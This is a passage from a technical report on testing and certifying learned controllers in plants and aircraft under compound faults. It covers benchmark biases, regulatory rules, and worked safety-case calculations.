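A plant stop in this benchmark is usually a protective trip, which means the safety equipment worked. Counting stops therefore measures how well an agent keeps the plant producing. In the four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, a prompt controlled shutdown could be the safest decision, but an agent that chose it would get no credit. The financial score has the same bias, because a fixed charge of $20,000 per stop accounts for about 90% of the $399,000 difference between the unattended plant and a fault-free one.

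The simulator also removes each fault, usually ten minutes after the unattended plant would have tripped. A run can therefore count as "recovered" if the agent only kept the plant from tripping until the simulator ended the drum leak. This fairly tests whether an agent can keep a plant running until a repair crew can fix the fault, provided that the crew arrives on schedule.

Because the tests paused the plant's clock during decisions, the results don't show a serious problem for the slower agents, which could act too late. Average decision times ranged from eight seconds for GPT-5 nano without a validator to 405 seconds for Mistral with the digital twin. A stopped reflux pump trips the plant after 414 seconds. If an alarm started the decision as soon as the pump stopped, Mistral with the digital twin would on average finish nine seconds before the trip. If detection took two minutes, as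 in the separate monitoring test, the average decision would be too slow in four of the 25 arrangements in the table, all of which use Qwen or Mistral with a 30-minute simulation. Faster computers would shorten these times.

The digital twin had an unrealistic advantage because it was an exact copy of the simulated plant and started from the plant's true state, including any active faults. A real twin would have to estimate the leak from measurements that other faults might have corrupted. The tested twin's 30-minute horizon was also short for the slower faults. An unattended drum leak takes 36 minutes to trip the plant, so a projection that starts in the first six minutes of the leak shows no trip even if the agent does nothing.

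The protective functions had a similar advantage because they read the plant's true state. The false pressure reading could affect the regulatory controller and the agent, but not the protective trip. The benchmark therefore cannot test the worst case in the earlier fault-tree example, where the controller and the trip shared a single gauge and one sensor fault could defeat both.

The acetone plant test included compound faults, but no people took part. A simulated shift operator asked to reset the protective functions after the faults had ended, but nobody overruled the agent, acted at the same time as it or misread its explanation. In NASA's flights, a person and an adaptive controller shared the same controls, with one simulated failure.

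### The missing experiment

The evidence so far suggests that single-fault tests can identify faults that will also be hard to handle in combination. It does not show that a controller that can manage each of two faults alone can manage them together, and there is almost no evidence on a learned controller facing two faults with a human operator in the loop. Filling these gaps would require testing the same controller under each fault alone and under both together, with the same set of operator responses in every case.

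Two faults, A and B, give four fault conditions: neither, A, B and both. The operator could do nothing, respond correctly or make a plausible mistake, such as lowering the level target during a leak, which brings the total to 12 cases. The plant's clock would keep running during decisions. The score would be the smallest remaining margin to a safety limit, and plant stops would be recorded separately.

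If L is the margin lost compared with the fault-free case, the extra cost of the combination is

L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B).

For the braking car with half braking and an accelerating driver, the combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 10.5 metres. If this difference were near zero, engineers could estimate the combined loss well by adding the separate ones. None of the published tests described here reports this difference for a learned controller.

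The experiment would also need repeated runs, because language models and sensor noise can produce different outcomes from the same starting point. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an increase in the failure rate from 20% to 40% takes about 80 runs per case. One pair of faults would take 960 runs, nearly twice the 500 agent runs in the acetone study. Testing all 45 pairs of the study's ten faults would take 13,440 runs, because pairs can share the fault-free and single-fault cases. At a minute of computing per run, that is just over nine days, plus the time the language models take to answer.

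Human crews cannot repeat a scenario 80 times without learning it. A practical test would use simulated operators for most runs, then give real crews the few combinations that added the most harm, along with the matching single-fault cases. At Halden, fourteen crews were enough to show that one misleading valve indicator had a large effect.

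## What regulators require and how the safety case is built

Regulators have to approve or reject systems now, before that experiment is done. Their rules state which combinations of faults a designer must handle and how much help the designer may expect from people. Regulators and standards bodies wrote most of these rules for conventional automation, but a learned controller that takes over a regulated function has to meet them too.

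### Where five sets of rules draw the line

| Rules | Faults the designer must handle | Help assumed from people | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners: 14 CFR 25.1309 | Any single failure; combinations, unless catastrophe is extremely improbable; extra limits if one failure is latent | The crew acts correctly on timely information | A probability for late or wrong responses |
| US reactors: single-failure criterion | An initiating event plus one failure and all its consequences | Manual actions, if time and information allow | A second independent failure, apart from a few listed events |
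| North American grid: NERC TPL-001 | Loss of any one element; listed double losses | Operators readjust the grid between some losses | A pass mark for a second loss before they readjust |
| Cars: ISO 26262 | Single faults and pairs | Enough drivers can control the hazard | Three or more independent faults, by default |
| Process plants: IEC 61511 | Any cause of a hazard, down to a target frequency | An operator may count as one layer of protection | Dependencies that the analyst does not notice |

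The aviation rule changed most recently. Its earlier wording, which CustomsMobile reproduces, required manufacturers to consider the probability of multiple and undetected failures but set no separate limit on latent failures. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added such limits, effective 26 September 2024 according to the US notification to the WTO's *Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade*. The amendment applies to newly certified aeroplanes, as AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024) reported, so types already in service can keep their old safety assessments.

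The new limits apply to a "significant latent failure", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* defines as a latent failure that would be hazardous or catastrophic in combination with one or more specific failures or events. Designers have to eliminate these failures where practical, or else shorten the time they can stay hidden. The strictest limits are for a catastrophe that needs only one latent failure and one more. Sofema Online's *Consideration Reference Notice of Proposed Change to FAA* gives the FAA's name for this case, "Catastrophic Single Latent Failure Plus One". The manufacturer must show that:

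1. adding more fault tolerance is impractical;
2. once the latent failure is present, the chance that another single failure causes the catastrophe is "remote", meaning at most 1 in 100,000 per flight hour;
3. the latent failures that could combine with each evident failure have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

The redundant channels from the earlier probability example show how these tests interact. Each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, and we now assume that losing both is catastrophic. If mechanics check the standby every 1,000 hours, the probability that it has already failed averages 0.005, five times the third limit. Checking it every 100 hours lowers the average to 0.0005, which meets the third limit, and the main channel just meets the second. But multiplying the main channel's failure rate by this average gives five catastrophes per billion flight hours, and the general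 rule allows one. To meet that rule, mechanics would have to check the standby every 20 hours, or the designer would have to add a third channel.

Failure rates suit parts that wear out or break at random. They don't suit defects in a trained network, because such a defect is present in every copy from the start and causes harm whenever its triggering inputs occur. Aviation addresses design errors through development assurance, which requires a stricter development process when the consequences of failure are worse. FAA guidance has also long treated assigning numerical probabilities to crew error as infeasible, so safety assessments usually handle late responses by making an assumption about what crews can do.

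For its highest safety grade, ISO 26262 requires that the car detect or the driver notice at least 90% of faults that are harmless alone, weighted by how often they occur. If such faults occur 1,000 times per billion hours, at most 100 may stay hidden. A design can meet this target and still contain two faults that are deadly together, because the percentage is calculated over all such faults, regardless of which ones combine. Rating a hazard "normally controllable" instead of "difficult to control" can lower the required grade by one step, so an optimistic assumption about drivers can also weaken the hardware requirements. Boeing's classification of the MCAS hazard as "major" similarly relied on an optimistic assumption about pilots and led to weaker requirements.

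Nuclear and grid rules rely more on lists of events. The US single-failure criterion counts everything that follows from one occurrence as one failure, so an electrical fault that stops five pumps is a single failure. A second, unrelated failure is outside the criterion. The NRC has covered some of these combinations with separate rules. In 1983 the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open its circuit breakers, and a year later the NRC required protection against a disturbance combined with a failed shutdown. A 1988 rule covers the loss of both outside power and the emergency generators. This approach produces clear requirements, but only for combinations that somebody has already recognised.

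Grid planners have to show that the network stays stable and within its limits after losing any one line, transformer or generator. They must also handle listed pairs of failures, such as a short circuit with a stuck breaker, or the loss of two circuits on the same tower. For two unrelated losses, the planner may assume that operators readjust the grid in between. If the second loss comes before they have done so, it counts as an "extreme event", which the planner has to study but the grid doesn't have to survive.

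That assumption is less reasonable in a storm. Suppose a region has 100 lines that each fail once a year, and its operators need 30 minutes to readjust the system after a failure. If failures are independent, about one in 175 is followed by another before the operators finish. In a storm that makes failures 50 times more frequent, the proportion rises to about one in four.

Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, the analyst estimates how often a hazard would begin, then multiplies by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails. This method does not depend on a list of fault combinations. The analyst can credit an ordinary control system with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten, and must assume that it causes a dangerous upset at least once in 100,000 hours, about eleven years of continuous running. These limits suit a learned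 controller well because they give no credit for excellent test results that nobody can extrapolate to an emergency. However, the multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent.

### What changed after the 737 MAX

After the accidents, the FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 on condition that Boeing changed the software, and it required simulator training for pilots. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. These changes make safety depend less on how quickly pilots respond, which is more reliable than assuming they will respond slightly more slowly.

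In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems that can act without a pilot's command. The law also barred the agency, after a two-year grace period, from certifying an airliner unless its alerting system helps the crew prioritise warnings. In 2022, Congress exempted two MAX models that were still awaiting certification, but required Boeing to add other safety features to the MAX fleet.

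The 2024 latent-failure limits would not have caught the MCAS problem, which involved only one equipment fault. The crew-related requirements in 25.1309 are more relevant. The crew must receive information in time to take corrective action, and designers must minimise crew errors that could create further hazards. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a separate section on crew and maintenance actions.

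The General Aviation Manufacturers Association has also published a method for examining crew errors, in which manufacturers define their assumptions about the crew, analyse the tasks and identify potential errors (GAMA, 2024). This is close to what the NTSB recommended for checking assumptions about pilots, but it is an industry publication, not a regulation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a related requirement for flight controls. After any single failure, the pilot must be able to continue and land safely "without requiring exceptional piloting skill or strength". None of these requirements specifies how often a crew will respond late or wrongly, so a manufacturer still has to justify its own estimate for each aircraft.

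### Law, drafts and guidance for learned controllers

As of October 2026, a developer of a learned controller faces established law that was not written for learned systems, one general AI law whose main duties do not yet apply, and a growing number of drafts.

The EU AI Act, which is already law, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people (Article 15). It mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it. A developer could cite both articles to support compound-fault tests with operators, but neither specifies how many or what kinds of combinations to test.

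*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has moved these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, including safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Aviation is handled separately because Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, so EASA has to bring the requirements into aviation's own rules.

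EASA published its first draft regulatory proposal on AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the draft covers supervised and unsupervised learning and is meant for AI that assists people (Level 1) or works alongside them (Level 2). A second proposal is due to apply this general framework to the separate rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that comments on the first proposal had closed and EASA's responses were still pending.

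Reinforcement learning, the method behind many of the controllers in this report, appears so far only in draft guidance. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. The concept papers are not law, but EASA said in Issue 02 (2024) that it may refer to this material in individual certification projects. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) mentions projects that were already doing so through special conditions, which bind one applicant. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites a traffic-detection system that EASA's AI programme manager thought might be certified early in 2026, though detecting other aircraft is much easier than steering one with a broken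 rudder.

A personal blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises the opening chapters of the new concept paper. Level 3 comprises Level 3A, in which a remote person steps in when the system raises an alert, and Level 3B, in which nobody is involved. Where no person is watching, an independent "operational oversight system" could do the monitoring, which closely resembles runtime assurance. Level 3A depends on a person taking over an unfamiliar emergency after a period of doing something else, which is the response people have most trouble with.

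The same account describes a proposed credit for "net safety benefit". If an AI system makes operations safer overall, its required assurance level could fall by one step, except for the most catastrophic failure conditions. There is a good argument for this, since refusing a system that prevents many ordinary accidents also leads to deaths. But evidence of an overall benefit comes mostly from ordinary operation, so the credit could reduce scrutiny of the rare combinations about which that evidence contains almost no information.

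Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots. The association wants human operators to remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warns against rules that might be read as giving AI operational authority. The Halden crews and the F-16 collision-avoidance system suggest that sole human authority is not always safer. A stronger argument for the pilots' position is that the available evidence includes very few tests of learned controllers in compound emergencies.

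The US FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan and imposes no requirements on applicants. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. The pendulum controller that retrained itself while a fallback ran the plant and NASA's adapting F-15B would both count as "learning" AI. The distinction is useful because test results apply to a network only until it changes, and a controller that adapts has changed by the time the next fault arrives.

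The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process standard for aviation products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025, with a first edition aimed at models trained before deployment. A standard like this gains regulatory force only when an authority accepts it as a way to comply. Nuclear regulators are at a similar stage. In 2024, the Canadian, UK and US regulators issued joint considerations on AI, which base the level of scrutiny a system needs on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. These considerations do not replace the single-failure criterion or the rules on diverse protection.

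Much of the new aviation guidance concerns "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the training data were suitable and that the trained model behaves correctly on inputs it has not seen. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) says EASA's objectives require quantified limits on how well a model generalises and evidence of stable behaviour across its whole operational design domain, including edge cases. It adds that no finite set of tests can establish this for a large range of inputs. Mathematical verification can cover a whole range at once, and researchers have used it to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. But a proof that a network responds correctly to its inputs does not help if a faulty sensor supplies believable false ones, so the safety case for the whole system has to address that fault.

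### A safety case for one controller

A safety case explains why a system is safe enough for a stated use, in enough detail that others can challenge individual steps. ASCOS, a European project on aviation certification, arranges the argument as a hierarchy of claims supported by evidence and divides it into modules. "Assurance contracts" record what each module needs from the others. These contracts are especially useful for compound faults, because the dangerous assumption is often that another team's equipment will work.

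Suppose a trained network sets the heating and the vent position on the acetone plant's column. A monitor checks the network's commands, and a fallback cuts the heat if the monitor rejects them. Separate equipment trips the heating at 1.35 bar, and a relief valve opens if the pressure keeps rising. The owner accepts the pressure exceeding the vessel's limit at most once in 50,000 years. That target and most of the frequencies below are invented.

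| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Top: the pressure exceeds the vessel's limit less than once in 50,000 years | The three claims below and a calculation for the protection layers | A route to high pressure that none of the lower claims covers |
| Envelope: from any state that the monitor accepts, cutting the heat keeps the pressure within the limit | Reachability calculation, measured delays, comparison with past upsets | The damaged column no longer behaves like the model |
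| Fault combinations: every listed combination stays in the envelope or meets working protection, and the rest fit within a stated frequency | Fault tree, inspection for shared causes, simulated pairs, independent search | Something unlisted disables both the controller and the protection |
| Operators: no action available to the crew, at any plausible time, defeats the other claims | Task analysis, drills with every alarm active, tests of interlocks | The crew has a power or a habit that the analysis left out |

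The envelope claim needs a declared operational design domain, but a developer can easily define one too narrow for the claim to be useful. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) derives the domain for a learned component from a description of how people will use the whole system, with collision avoidance as the example. If that description covers only normal operation, every compound fault lies outside the domain. The learned controller would then have to hand over at the start of each emergency, and the safety case would rest on the fallback and the crew. This design is legitimate if the safety case covers the handover and does not use the controller's good test results as evidence about emergencies.

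The calculation for the protection layers starts with the minimum rate in IEC 61511, one dangerous upset from the controller in about eleven years. If the trip and the relief valve each fail on one demand in 100, the controller causes excess pressure about once in 114,000 years. Including a pressure gauge that reads low once in 50 years brings the total to about once in 93,000 years if the trip has a separate gauge, which meets the target. The calculation takes no credit for the monitor and the fallback. They may well prevent many upsets, but leaving them out means that an error in the envelope calculation cannot by itself invalidate the top claim.

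### How a reviewer attacks it

The quickest test is to cross out one component everywhere it appears. If the trip shares the controller's gauge, as in the earlier fault-tree example, a falsely low reading defeats both, leaving only the relief valve. The expected frequency rises to once in 4,800 years, about ten times the target, although every component is as reliable as before. The reviewer can repeat this for the electrical supply, the compressed air that moves the valves, the technician who calibrates both gauges, and the simulation model used for both training and testing.

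The claim about operators should be tested in the same way. If the crew may bypass the trip during start-up and the bypass stays on for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, the trip is unavailable about twice as often and the total rises to just over the target. The result is much worse if crews bypass the trip during upsets because they believe it is about to act on a false reading. If they do so in one upset out of ten, the vessel exceeds its limit about once in 8,500 years. An annual average for the bypass would hide this because it doesn't account for why crews use it.

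In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions that suit this stage of a review, including whether the validation evidence covers abnormal conditions and whether the human role is realistic in them. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A reviewer can explore these questions in the control room, for example by showing an operator the display from a simulated compound fault, without identifying the fault, and asking what is wrong and what they would do next. If the safety case depends on the operator distrusting a gauge that looks normal, a few such conversations may be enough to show that the case does not hold.

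The reviewer should also repeat a random sample of the simulated runs from their stored seeds. If 1% of the reported passes are wrong, repeating 300 runs has about a 95% chance of exposing at least one error. The runs that the developer excluded are worth reading first, because failures marked "unrealistic operator" are the most likely to include the response that an actual crew will give.

If the safety case is strong, the owner can answer some of these objections by narrowing it. The owner could keep the top claim by fitting a second gauge or disabling the bypass key whenever the plant is running. Lowering the plant's throughput might preserve the envelope claim by leaving more time before the pressure reaches its limit. A defeater is therefore not necessarily a reason to reject the controller, but the owner has to change the plant or the claim, and adding a sentence about operator vigilance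 is not enough.

### What reopens the case

Approval applies to a particular controller, plant and way of working. A change to any of them reopens the claims that depended on it.

| Change | Claims to reopen | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the network | Fault combinations and operators; also the envelope, if its proof depends on the network | New random runs, a new search, and drills if the behaviour looks different to the crew |
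| A new procedure or alarm | Operators; also the envelope, if delays change | Timed drills with several simultaneous alarms |
| A replaced gauge, valve or supply | Fault combinations and envelope | A new check for shared causes, and measured delays |
| An upset that nobody predicted | Every claim that ruled it out | An explanation, a repeat in simulation, and a search for related cases |

Retraining is the change that developers most want to make with little effort. With a monitor like the one Wan and colleagues describe, the envelope proof still holds for a new network, but the claim about operators may fail. If the old network always opened the vent a little before the pressure alarm, the crew may have learned to treat a closed vent as a sign of trouble. A better network that opens the vent later would then prompt interventions that nobody saw in the original drills.

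Small procedural changes can do as much damage. When the reflux pump stops, the operator has 4.9 minutes between the software's confirmation and the trip. A crew that normally starts the standby pump in three minutes can do so in time, but if management adds a two-minute telephone check with the field operator, the same crew starts it about six seconds after the trip. The person who adds the check may be responding sensibly to another incident and may never have seen the safety case. Each procedure that the case relies on should therefore state the claim it supports and the time limit.

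The owner can decide in advance how many unexpected events in service are too many. The case assumed that the controller would cause one dangerous upset about every eleven years on average. At that rate, the probability of one upset in the first year is about 8%, so one would not be strong evidence against the assumption. The probability of two or more is about 1 in 280, so if that happens, the owner should stop relying on the assumed rate. A single event is also reason enough to stop relying on that rate if it shows a mechanism that the case had ruled out, such as one power supply failure disabling both the controller and the trip. Until someone explains the event, it is safer to run the column with the conventional controller.

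A controller that keeps learning makes this kind of approval difficult because, in principle, every change to its weights reopens the safety case. The owner could approve a fixed range of weights and show that all the claims hold throughout it, or let the network learn offline and release new versions a few times a year. Offline releases give up some adaptation to damage, which is the main reason for having an adaptive controller. Approving a fixed range keeps more of that adaptation but requires a much harder proof.

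### Where the combinations stop

The strongest practical objection to compound-fault requirements is that they have no natural stopping point. The acetone plant's 18 faults can form 262,143 combinations, even without varying onset times or operator responses. If a regulator accepts tests of fault pairs, someone can still ask for triples. Developers could spend their whole budget on increasingly unlikely emergencies, or avoid learned controllers that would have prevented common accidents.

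Probability limits are one way to decide how many simultaneous faults to consider. If each of the 18 faults has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of being present during an upset, some pair is present in about one upset in 6,500 and some triple in about one in 1.2 million. Larger combinations are far rarer still, so a designer can stop when the total probability of the remaining combinations falls below a stated share of the target. But this works only for faults with known rates and no important shared causes. A power failure that disables five components in one upset out of 100,000 would be about twelve times as likely as all the independent triples together. The rates of untested weaknesses in a network and of operator mistakes are not known reliably enough for this calculation.

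Independent protection gives a better answer where it is available. The column's trip responds to pressure, whatever combination of faults, commands and human mistakes caused it. Suppose the owner reserves a tenth of the target, or one event in 500,000 years, for everything nobody tested. Without the trip and relief valve, the owner would have to show that untested combinations are that rare, which no amount of simulation could do convincingly. With both in place, the risk would stay within the reserved share even if untested combinations pushed the column to its trip pressure once in 50 years. The owner can compare that rate with experience from similar plants and monitor it in service.

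The requirements then don't have to cover every larger combination of faults inside the control system. Testers still have to look for anything that also disables or overloads the protective trip or relief valve, or that causes harm through a quantity neither of them measures. That search should include operators' actions, because operators may hold the bypass key.

This answer is less useful for aircraft, because a pilot cannot shut down an aeroplane in mid-air. Some functions have a partial equivalent, such as disconnecting an adaptive controller and flying with a simple one, but the simple controller needs working actuators and a pilot who knows that it is active. For flight controls, the stopping point therefore depends more on failure rates and assumptions about the crew, which are the weaker kinds of evidence. Regulators can reasonably demand more compound-fault testing for flight controls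 than for a plant with a well-separated trip, and be slower to give a learned controller full authority.
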